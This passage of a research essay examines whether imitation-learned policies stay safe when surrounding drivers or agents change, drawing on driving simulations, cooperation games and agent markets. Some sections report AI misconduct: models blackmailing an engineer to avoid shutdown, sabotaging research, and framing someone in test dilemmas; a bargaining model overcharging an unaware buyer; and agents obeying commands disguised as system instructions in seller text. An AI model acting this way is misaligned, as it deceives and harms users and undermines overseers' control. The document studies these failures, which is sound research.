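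The learner queries the demonstrator less often over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator is in charge stay unlikely when the learner is. Unlike the other methods, theirs doesn't need an environment that resets after every mistake, so it suits a car, which can't start over after a crash.

The guarantee is numerically very weak. With two possible actions, a learner that initially assigns 1% probability to the true model of the demonstrator must consider models down to about a hundred-thousandth of the weight of the leading ones to keep the risk of wrongly dropping the true model below 0.1%. Over 100 steps, the formula then limits the probability of a bad event only if the demonstrator would cause it less than once in 10^15,000,000 times. The learner did far better than this with the travel agent, so the theorem is better evidence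 that the method works in principle than of how safe it would be on a road.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the learner's models include the true demonstrator, which they concede is often infeasible. If all the models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement between them, so the learner doesn't ask for help. A human may also be too slow to help in an emergency, and many cars may need help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

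Their main result also requires other actors to respond to the learner's actions as they would if the demonstrator had taken them. The restaurant clients meet this condition because they see only the recommendations. Pedestrians violate it if they recognise a driverless car and step out because of what they have heard about it. The learner could then act exactly as its demonstrator would have and still have more accidents.

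### Gain and harm

These theorems all concern players' rewards and incentives to change behaviour. A cyclist injured when two cars compete for the same space on the road may not be a player in the game. In that case, neither the value gap nor the regret gap includes the injury, so it has to be added as a separate quantity.

If everyone behaves as before, exact copying keeps this harm the same. A copy that matches how often each state and action occurs will match the average of anything that depends only on states and actions, including injuries. Once others change their behaviour, that no longer follows. Let D be the expected harm and φ the new behaviour of the people around the copy. Total harm then rises by

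[D(copy, φ) − D(demonstrator, φ)] + [D(demonstrator, φ) − D(demonstrator, usual)].

The first bracket is the extra harm from having the copy instead of the demonstrator among people who behave in the new way. The second is the harm their new behaviour would have caused even with the demonstrator. The new behaviour changes the frequencies, f, in the earlier formula for expected harm.

A player can gain a lot by deviating without harming anyone. In Tang and colleagues' example, the players share every reward, so when the first player gains 98 points by deviating, the second player gains 98 too. Serious harm can also come from deviations that gain very little. Suppose drivers save five seconds each time they cut in on a copied car, and one cut-in in 10,000 makes the car brake so hard that a motorcyclist behind it crashes. The regret gap would look small, because a driver gains only five seconds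 by cutting in. After 100,000 cut-ins, drivers would have saved about 139 hours in total, and ten motorcyclists would have crashed.

When a company trains a simulated opponent against its copy, it should therefore count injuries to everyone in the simulation as well as the opponent's gains. The company could also train an opponent to cause as much harm as possible. This would reveal more of the dangerous states but greatly overstate how often ordinary road users would cause them.

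## Learned driving and game-playing agents with unfamiliar partners

The theorems show that a copied policy can do well with familiar partners and still have serious weaknesses, but they don't show how often trained agents have them. Researchers test this by training a policy, stopping the training, and then replacing the agents around it. They have done so in cooperative games and, more recently, in simulated traffic.

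### Cooking partners and background agents

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. The researchers trained agents in five kitchens by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did very well together but much worse with people, who didn't follow the routines the copies had settled into.

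The researchers also trained a clone to imitate recorded human players, then trained other agents with the clone as their partner. Those agents generally did better with people than the self-play agents did. The researchers built a second clone from separate recordings for the simulated tests, so that no agent was tested with the partner it had trained with.

Leibo and colleagues (2021) standardized this kind of test in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Developers can train their agents in a game however they like, but never with the background agents used in the test. The developer's agents are the minority in some of the more than 80 tests and the majority in others. The score is the average reward of the developer's agents, so it doesn't measure any harm they do to the background agents.

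Later work has reduced the problem in Overcooked. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021) trained an agent with many different self-play agents, including early, clumsy versions of them. It scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a human clone. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha et al., 2025) kept a single partner but varied the kitchen, and also improved cooperation with people. Varied training therefore seems to help, even when the partner stays the same. But a misunderstanding in Overcooked only means that fewer soups are delivered, and none of these agents learned by copying cautious players.

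### Replayed and reactive traffic

The simplest way to surround a simulated car with traffic is to replay a recording, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. If the tested car brakes a second earlier than the recorded driver did, the replayed car behind can't react and may hit it. This could explain some of their self-play policy's collisions among replayed human drivers. In reactive traffic, a model controls the other vehicles, so they can brake or change course in response to the tested car.

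Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much it matters whether simulated traffic is replayed or reactive. They ran four planners, programs that turn sensor data into a driving path, through 656 pairs of simulated drives. Both drives in a pair started from the same scene, but one replayed recorded traffic and the other used reactive vehicles, which followed their recorded paths until something blocked them and then braked.

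| Collisions in 656 drives | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Planner at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Planner not at fault | 195 | 9 |

Almost all the collisions in the bottom row under replay were from behind, and only 6% of them followed hard braking by the tested car. The increase in the top row could be due to chance, or it could occur because a drive that no longer ends in a rear-end collision gives the planner more time to make its own mistakes.

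Replay is especially biased against a cautious copy, because a car that drives more slowly than the recorded driver gets in the way of the replayed cars behind it. Reactive traffic that always brakes in time has the opposite bias, because it would hide the kind of rear-end crash that antilock brakes seem to have caused on wet roads. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

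Baidu, which runs driverless taxis, reports a similar contrast in *Apollo World* (2026). Its taxi software completed 92.3% of ordinary scenes without a collision when other vehicles replayed recorded motion, and 98.9% when they reacted to it. In a set of recorded traffic conflicts, the figures were 0% and 93.7%. Baidu first trained the reactive vehicles to imitate recorded motion, then penalised collisions in further training, which lowered their collision rate on ordinary scenes from 1.5% to 0.6%. Reactive vehicles can thus become better at avoiding crashes than the human-like behaviour they started from, which makes a planner tested among them look safer.

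### One planner in different traffic

Waymo's researchers showed the limits of pure imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022). They trained driving policies on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and sorted the test scenes by difficulty. Imitation did well in easy scenes that the recordings covered. Adding reinforcement learning, with penalties for unsafe driving, reduced failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%. But a scene that is hard because of its layout or timing differs from one in which the other drivers have changed their habits.

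Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, changed those habits directly. They took 1,000 highly interactive scenes, such as merges and turns across traffic, from Waymo's recordings. In each scene, a planner steered one car towards a goal and a separate model steered the other vehicles. One planner, SMART, is a behavioural clone of the human drivers in Waymo's data. Another learned by self-play and was rewarded only for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying off the edge of the road. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each planner caused a collision.

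| Surrounding traffic | Behavioural clone | Self-play planner |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the clone | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Copies of the self-play planner | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Simple rule-based drivers | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| Aggressive drivers | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Normal drivers | 22.9 | 5.0 |
| Cautious drivers | 35.7 | 5.1 |
| Replayed humans | 8.7 | 21.2 |

The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are one trained policy with different settings. The cautious version incurs a penalty whenever it drives faster than 36 km/h and whenever it is on course to reach the car ahead within eight seconds. For the aggressive version, the thresholds are 162 km/h and one second.

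The clone caused eight times as many collisions among cautious drivers as among its own copies, and twice as many as among aggressive drivers. The order was the same in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which are mostly easier, with collision rates of 2.0% among copies, 9.7% among aggressive drivers and 19.3% among cautious ones. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that the clone has a poor model of drivers who yield. It learned from people who usually go when it is their turn, but some of the cautious drivers waited at a junction for the whole scene, and one reversed to let another car turn.

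There are other possible reasons. The scenes start from real recordings, so many cautious drivers may begin above their preferred speed and brake immediately, which gives the car behind little warning. The two rule-based planners, which don't imitate anyone, also caused more collisions among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones (6.9% against 3.4% for the better planner). The clone's rate was still much higher than theirs.

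The way the study assigns fault also affects the comparison. A planner is at fault if it hits a stationary car or runs into one ahead, but usually not if another car hits it from behind. Slow traffic creates more chances for at-fault collisions, while aggressive traffic probably causes more collisions from behind, which the table leaves out. The table is therefore good evidence that a clone's safety depends on its surroundings, but poor evidence that aggressive traffic is safer for it.

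Counting all collisions can give the opposite order. In *Apollo World*, simulated vehicles collided with the tested car in 2.1% of scenes when they were conservative and 15.6% when they were aggressive. These scenes had unusually dense traffic. Baidu made the vehicles more aggressive partly by favouring movements that brought them close to the tested car, so some of the increase follows from how aggressiveness was defined.

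A single hostile driver can also make learned planners fail more often. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares ordinary scenes with versions in which one driver acts against the tested car. Two learned planners failed more often in the altered scenes, by 5 to 15 percentage points, almost always because they caused a collision with that driver. In 82 scenes where the car ahead braked, the failure rate rose from 14% to 57% for one planner and from 9% to 28% for the other, which is trained by imitation. These scenes show what an attacker could achieve, but ordinary drivers would have little reason to behave this way.

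Some changes in traffic do little harm. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a driving system with a learned model that predicts whether an action is dangerous. When the researchers made the surrounding drivers leave shorter gaps, brake harder and change lanes more eagerly, the system collided in 1.8 to 3.0% of cases, compared with 2.4% among the usual drivers. The model still detected 95% of dangerous actions. A policy that predicts what will happen next may cope better with new drivers than one that only copies actions, provided its predictions stay accurate.

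### Driving learned by self-play

The self-play planner in the table has a different weakness from the clone. It caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes among planners of its own kind, but in 4 to 5% among most other drivers. Its 21.2% rate among replayed humans is probably inflated, because those drivers can't brake for it. Even among rule-based drivers, which can brake, the rate was eight times as high as among its own kind.

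Distelzweig and colleagues tested the planner at intervals during 100 billion steps of simulated driving, and its collision rate among rule-based drivers did not fall steadily with more training. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic was larger with a more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane-keeping.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation and was trained without human data, yet it beat earlier specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, including one based on recorded human traffic. It averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. During training, each simulated driver received its own weights for goals such as comfort and avoiding collisions, so the policy met many driving styles even though the same network controlled them all.

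This kind of variety may also need a lot of training. Distelzweig and colleagues used the same technique for their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, but trained them for about 20 hours instead of ten days. When the normal version drove the tested car among rule-based drivers, it caused a collision in 3.7% of scenes, only slightly below the 4.0% for the planner trained without varied styles. The two also differ in their rewards and controls, so the comparison is rough.

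In the same experiment, when the researchers halved the normal driver's speed threshold, its collision rate in unfamiliar traffic fell only from 3.7% to 3.6%. When they removed its penalty for closing in on the car ahead, the rate rose to 4.8%. Some precautions therefore matter more than others, and a company that selects demonstrators because they drive slowly may gain little.

Tests among copies would make caution look much more effective. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trained three self-play drivers with different penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, then tested each among copies of itself. The cautious driver's collision rate was 0%, compared with 4.4% for the aggressive one. That difference could come from the cautious driver's own behaviour or from the equally cautious drivers around it.

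Distelzweig and colleagues reduced the problem by combining two planners. A rule-based planner proposes 15 ways to continue and scores each for safety, progress and comfort. If all of them fail, the self-play policy suggests up to eight actions, and the system simulates each for one second before choosing one. This hybrid caused collisions in 0.3% of scenes when surrounded by copies of the self-play policy and in 3.6% when surrounded by cautious drivers. It did better than the self-play planner in every kind of traffic in the table, but its collision rate still varied twelvefold across the kinds of traffic that could react to it.

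### Copying limits instead of actions

A company could infer the limits that careful drivers respect and let its car choose its own actions within them, instead of copying the drivers' actions. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. It assumes that the demonstrators may have different goals, such as turning left or driving fast, but all respect the same unknown limits.

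The method summarises each demonstrator's policy π_i as a list of numbers f(π_i), which records how often events such as speeding occur. Each limit sets a maximum for some weighted sum of these numbers. If two policies respect all the limits, so does any policy whose numbers are a weighted average of theirs. The method therefore accepts every policy π for which

f(π) = Σ λ_i f(π_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1,

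and looks among these for the one that best achieves the new goal.

Suppose one demonstrator speeds 20% of the time and gets too close to other cars 4% of the time, while another speeds 10% of the time and gets too close 12% of the time. The method accepts a policy with rates of 15% and 8%, halfway between them. It rejects one with 20% and 12%, because the limit might apply to the total of the two rates. It also rejects one with 5% and 2%, because nothing in the demonstrations proves that less speeding is safer. A company could add that assumption itself.

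The researchers tested the method in a simulated four-way junction. In the "defensive to aggressive" test, the demonstrators drove among very defensive drivers, who kept large distances, and the learner then had to drive among very aggressive ones, who kept small distances. The learner's goal stayed the same in this test, but a separate test changed it from turning left or right to going straight.

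Copied policies that had been safe among the defensive drivers broke the safety limits among the aggressive ones, while the policies found by the new method stayed within them. Lindner and colleagues reused the demonstrators' own policies, so copying errors can't explain the failure. This is direct evidence that an exact copy of a safe driver can become unsafe when the surrounding population changes.

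But the result is less alarming than it sounds. The limits covered speeding, distance and leaving the road as well as collisions, so a copy could break one without crashing. Aggressive drivers could push the car over the distance limit just by coming close to it. The baseline also picked whichever of its copies best achieved the learner's goal, which may have favoured the less careful ones. The demonstrators were not necessarily cautious, since they only had to respect the limits, which allowed collisions in up to 5% of time steps.

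The new method also had an advantage over the copies because it searched for a new policy in the aggressive traffic. If it found no policy within the limits, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there. The inferred limits carry over to new traffic because they depend only on how often each event happens. But a company has to measure those frequencies again in the new traffic, and again if other drivers later adapt to the car.

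### Which changes a guarantee covers

Some imitation methods come with a guarantee that holds under specified changes. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) addresses two, the copied policy's own small errors and unexpected forces, both of which can carry the system away from the expert's path. An additional controller counteracts the forces while the system runs and keeps the range of states the system may reach within a distance ρ of the range expected without those forces.

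The training then prepares the copy for that whole range. For every probability distribution Q of states within distance ρ of the expert's path, it considers the average difference between the copy's action and an estimate of the expert's. It minimises the largest of these averages,

max over Q of E_Q |π(x) − π_E(x)|,

where π is the copy and π_E the expert. It also matches how quickly their actions change from one state to the next, and penalises the copy for coming too close to a forbidden area. With n straight boundaries and a permitted risk δ, the required safety margin is ρ / √(δ/n). For two boundaries and a 5% risk, this is about 6.3 times ρ, so a possible deviation of 1 cm requires a margin of about 6 cm.

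In a simulation, an expert flew a drone in a circle that touched the edge of a forbidden area. An ordinary copy followed the circle in calm conditions but drifted off it under disturbances. The controller brought the copy back towards the circle, but the drone still entered the forbidden area. Only the full method kept the drone out, by deviating from the expert's path near the edge.

This guarantee does not cover responsive agents. The model contains one drone, random noise and a force that depends on the drone's state, but nothing that has goals or learns what the drone will do. The method could in principle tolerate other drivers whose reactions keep the car within ρ of the expert's path, but a driver who discovers that the car always makes room may push it much further from that path. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose ρ empirically in their test, which a company cannot do for responses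 that have not happened yet.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, do include other agents. Their method lets a copied policy propose an action and then passes it through a safety layer, which changes any action that it can't verify as safe. For an action a in situation s, the layer considers

w(s, a) = min over π of max over σ of max over t of d(s_t),

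where π is what the car does next, σ is what everyone else does, and d is positive in an unsafe situation. If w is zero or less, the car has some way to stay safe, such as an emergency stop, even if the others behave as badly as the model allows. It doesn't matter whether they do so because they are new to the area or because they have learned to exploit the car.

The guarantee depends on which behaviours the model allows. If a neighbouring car may swerve sideways at any moment, the car can never drive alongside another. Excluding that behaviour from the model makes this possible, but the guarantee no longer holds once someone swerves. A car that prepares for the worst will also yield often, and other drivers may be able to exploit this even if they can't make it crash.

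The layer should also be part of training. Geiger and Straehle prove that the copy's error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive, whereas it can grow with the square of the length if engineers add the layer only after training. The layer's corrections lead the car into situations the demonstrators never visited, and a copy trained without the layer has not learned how to continue from them.

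### The missing experiment

None of these studies selects cautious drivers, trains a copy of them and tests that fixed copy in a changed population. Distelzweig and colleagues changed the population around a clone of ordinary drivers. Lindner and colleagues used exact copies of drivers who respected certain limits, but did not select those drivers for caution. The cautious driver in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* learned by self-play and met only copies of itself in that test.

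Researchers could run the missing experiment in a simulator, with artificial drivers of varying caution as demonstrators. They would train one copy on the most cautious drivers, one on all of them, and one on a random group with as much data as the cautious group, because selecting drivers also reduces the amount of data. They could then test both the copies and the demonstrators in the new traffic, which would show how much of any problem comes from copying. Recordings of human drivers don't allow this comparison because the people in them can't be placed in the new traffic.

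They would then stop the training and test the copies and the demonstrators in the same scenes, first in the original traffic and then in more aggressive and more cautious traffic. In further tests, copies would make up 10%, 50% and 100% of the traffic. The table shows invented percentages of scenes with a collision for one such change in traffic.

| Tested driver | Original traffic | Changed traffic | Increase |
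|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious demonstrators | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy of the cautious demonstrators | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Copy of all demonstrators | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, selecting cautious drivers would nearly halve collisions in the original traffic but make them slightly more common in the changed traffic. The copy's collision rate rises by 2.0 points and the demonstrators' by only 0.5, so the other 1.5 points would come from how the copy generalises. Better coverage might remove those 1.5 points. If the demonstrators' rate had also risen by 2.0 points, even a perfect copy's rate would have risen by that much.

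The researchers should count every collision, including those between other vehicles. They should also report collisions per kilometre, because a car stuck behind cautious drivers covers less distance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates of 1.0% and 1.5%, they would need about 7,700 scenes for each driver in each kind of traffic. The simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used takes 1.84 seconds per scene with a rule-based driver, so 7,700 scenes would take about four hours on one processor core.

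A harder part of the experiment would let the other drivers adapt. The researchers could train one group to save time around the cautious copy and another to save time around the cautious demonstrators, then compare how much time each group gains and how many collisions follow. This would measure both the regret gap and the resulting harm. Human volunteers should also drive among the copies for several weeks, because they may not find the same tricks as simulated drivers.

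## Language-model agents among greedy or careless agents

Language models learn largely by imitation, some of it selective. They are also easier than cars to test among different kinds of agents, because researchers can put several models in a text-based game and make some of them greedy or dishonest. Most of these experiments use ordinary models rather than ones trained for caution, but they show what can happen to cooperative behaviour when other agents don't cooperate.

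### How much of a language model is a copy

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of mostly human text. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next fragment as the action. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, careful or not. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model learns to simulate many characters this way, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

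The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples of the conduct the developer wants. These are often conversations that another language model wrote and filtered. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also trains them on a long description of the values and behaviour it intends. That description, *Claude's Constitution*, acknowledges that the models don't always live up to it.

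Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no demonstrator showed, so a finished model's behaviour, good or bad, can't be attributed to copying alone.

A language model also differs from the copied driver in earlier examples because it takes the conversation so far into account when it acts. Without further training, it can stop trusting a partner who cheats. It might also adopt the habits of careless partners, since pre-training taught it to continue a text consistently with what came before.

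### A shared lake and a greedy newcomer

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for 12 months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If less than five tons of fish are left, the lake collapses. Otherwise, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. The other two versions use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a shared river.

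If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, the stock is no smaller next month as long as

2(h − x) ≥ h.

They can therefore take half of what is there. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or ten each.

The researchers ran each model 15 times, five in each version, with the same model controlling all the agents. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. Eight other models in the main comparison never did, and usually exhausted the resource within a month or two. All of these models are old and much weaker than current ones.

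Piatti and colleagues tested how robust the cooperation was by letting four GPT-4o agents manage the resource for three months and then adding a fifth, which they instructed to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others.

| | Five ordinary agents | Four agents and a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53% | 33% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total harvest per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
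| Equality of harvests (100 = equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The top row amounts to five successful runs instead of eight. A gap of at least three runs would occur nearly half the time even if the newcomer made no difference. The fall in the harvest is stronger evidence, because 34.8 is far below the 95% range around the original figure (51 to 81). The newcomer's absence in the first three months could explain about six units of the fall. The newcomer also didn't know what the group had agreed, so the test doesn't show how much of the damage came from greed.

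In one run the paper describes, the greedy newcomer took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after discussions with the cooperative agents. It may have been unusually easy to persuade because it was the same model with a different instruction. The group's defence also depended on communication, which reduced overuse of the resource by 21% in a separate comparison but would do little against a newcomer that ignored messages.

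Without any such adjustment, a cautious rule can wipe out the fish. Suppose four agents have learned to catch ten tons each, which is sustainable in a full lake with five agents. A newcomer catches 30 tons once and never fishes again. After that month 30 tons remain, which double to 60. The four catch their usual 40, leaving 20, which double to 40. The next month they catch all of it. If they had learned to take a tenth of the stock each, the lake would have recovered. Both rules produce the same catches in a full lake, so a policy copied from recordings of one could follow either rule.

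Piatti and colleagues got better results when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The prompt, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reproduces, also gives the agents the sustainable limit for that month. The improvement might mean that agents cope better when they understand the reason for restraint, but some of it could come from being told the limit.

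### Generosity learned among copies

In GovSim the researchers changed the surrounding agents and watched how the others reacted. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) instead let agents copy one another over ten generations of a donor game. Twelve agents start with ten units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. One agent in each pair decides how much to give up, and the other receives twice that amount. The agents then switch roles for the next round, with new partners. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. But donors see what the recipient gave in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner had behaved before that, so a reputation for generosity can bring larger donations later.

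After each game the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions. Agents finish a game with the ten units they started with if nobody gives anything, and with 30,720 on average if everyone always gives everything.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies with each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies, rose and then crashed in several of the Gemini 1.5 Flash societies, and declined in all five GPT-4o societies. In the paper's sample strategies, Claude's opening donation rises from 40% of its units in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's falls from 20% to 6%.

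The three successful Claude societies donated an average of 50 to 54% in their first generation, and the two that failed donated 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs to start above some threshold. That is plausible, but the three successes would also have the three highest starting points by chance one time in ten.

Every society used the same rule of copying the richest agents, but selection increasingly favoured generous agents in six generations of the best Claude society and in only two of the best GPT-4o society. Generosity makes agents richer when others reward it, so whether copying the richest agents spreads generosity or selfishness depends on the population.

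With an option to punish, donors could spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Claude societies tended to end up richer with this option than without it, while Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and left their societies poorer.

Within each society all agents ran on the same model, whereas Melting Pot tests agents among unfamiliar ones. The printed strategies give some idea of what would happen in a mixed society. The Claude strategy from the tenth generation opens by giving 62% of its units, and it still gives about a quarter of them to a recipient who gave nothing last time. Among agents who never give, it would end the game with one or two of its original ten units. It evolved among agents who nearly always gave something back, so it didn't need a much stronger defence. It would not survive into the next generation, and the new agents would read advice from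 the agents who had taken its units.

### Newer models and mixed groups

More recent models seem less likely to be exploited in this way, because they may not cooperate at all. *CoopEval* (2026) paired different models in social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to act selfishly although everyone would do better if all cooperated. Without added rules encouraging cooperation, every modern model it tested defected throughout. But Vallinder and Hughes cite research in which GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people do in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known social dilemma.

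Defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma is a best response whatever the partner does, so no partner can exploit a model that defects. Two defectors still earn less than two cooperators would, a loss that the regret gap doesn't capture. *CoopEval* also tested rules designed to make cooperation worthwhile and found that some worked much better than others in mixed groups. The reasons the models gave for most of their decisions included self-interest. If self-interest is really why they cooperate under the better rules, their cooperation depends partly on those rules and could disappear in a market or office that lacks them.

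*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in a repeated dilemma played on a network. The models' overall level of cooperation could resemble that of human groups, but individual models followed different rules than people do when reacting to their neighbours, and random errors in following the human rule didn't explain the difference.

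This is a serious problem for anyone who checks a copy by its average behaviour. Suppose people cooperate with cooperative neighbours 90% of the time and with selfish ones 10% of the time, while a model cooperates with everyone 74% of the time. If 80% of neighbours are cooperative, both cooperate in 74% of encounters. If only 20% are, people cooperate in 26% of encounters and the model still cooperates in 74%. The study did include groups in which a fifth of the agents acted at random, which is a better check than testing only the original mix.

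*SODE* (2026) changes the mix of a group more systematically. It puts five copies of a model in a repeated game with anonymous partners and instructs none, two or all of them to keep cooperating and not to retaliate. The idea comes from earlier research in which steadfast cooperators helped prevent the usual collapse of cooperation near the end of such games. Those cautious agents improved their neighbours' behaviour, but a model that learned to cooperate by imitation may stop sooner than one instructed to keep cooperating.

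### Shopping and bargaining

Many companies want language models to buy and sell on people's behalf, but the other side of a trade has a reason to take advantage of the models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which assistants order meals or hire contractors for customers. In one experiment, some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or commands disguised as system instructions.

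Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the strongest disguised commands had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to exploit, and disguised commands often diverted all of these models' payments to the manipulative business.

Resistance to lies did not stop the models from strongly favouring the first offer they received. In a test of whether they compared offers, all of them chose the first one 60 to 100% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that reached 100% in some conditions. Businesses that answered first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

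Accepting the first offer is harmless if all offers are equally good, but it becomes harmful when the sellers change. Bansal and colleagues found that when assistants got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 4% with GPT-4o. They suspect that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

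The losses could be larger if sellers learned about the habit. In the simulation, a satisfied customer values an order at twice its average price, so an order that averages $20 is worth $40. A fast seller that charges $30 instead of $20 increases its revenue by half and cuts the customer's benefit from $20 to $10. Nothing looks wrong, because the customer still benefits. The simulated businesses couldn't learn to do this because neither side of the market adapted to past results. The experiment therefore covers sellers who are dishonest from the start, but not those who discover a weakness over time.

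Studies of one-to-one bargaining suggest that language models don't adapt much to the other side. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) put buyers or sellers in either a strong position, with a good alternative deal and little time pressure, or a weak one. The seller's strength made little difference to how the models negotiated, and their responses to strong buyers were inconsistent. In four of six scenarios, GPT-4.1-nano's negotiations ended at $235,000, the best possible price for the seller.

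Knowing more about the other side didn't reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their partners wanted. The agents represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning but often conceded without getting anything valuable in return, and opening offers largely determined the final deal. Such agents are therefore poor at exploiting a cautious partner and vulnerable to anyone who opens with an extreme offer.

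In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and OpenAI's o3 did best overall. The choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. A test against one seller could therefore make several buyers look equally competent even if they would get very different discounts from other sellers.

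Language models can act dishonestly without special training. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both buyer and seller. The seller could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice but offered it to an unaware buyer for $1.95, which it called a fair price. Overall, though, models exploited private information less fully than game theory predicts.

Reinforcement learning made this worse. Training the small model Qwen3-8B to get better deals made it a stronger but less honest bargainer. When buyer and seller trained together, the seller came out ahead instead of the two reaching a fair compromise, and their combined gain was smaller than that of untrained agents. This is the clearest case here of agents adapting to each other, and it suggests that tests among untrained models may understate what a cautious model will face once its partners have trained for profit.

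### Good examples or good reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on cautious examples and then tested what it learned, which none of these game and market studies does. However, they changed the situation, not the surrounding population. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas, used a language model to filter out the responses in which Claude misbehaved, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the good responses.

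The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Fine-tuning examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
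| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row shows the simplest form of selective imitation, which removed only a third of the misbehaviour. A model that copied those responses exactly would never have misbehaved in the training dilemmas, so the remaining 15% must come from imperfect copying or from a failure to apply the lesson to slightly different cases. For the third row, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions that led it to discuss its values, then removed those instructions before training. The resulting examples showed much the same actions with better explanations.

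Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The advice data did better in those audits, even though the dilemmas in it were the user's and not the model's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic had changed its methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

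The quality of the explanations seems to matter much more than whether the data consists of advice or examples. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of the model using tools to act by itself. They think that in situations the safety examples don't cover, a model behaves according to what it learned in pre-training, including from stories about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. If they are right, selecting careful demonstrators doesn't remove the influence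 of careless ones, because the model has already learned from both and may imitate the careless ones in situations the careful examples don't cover.

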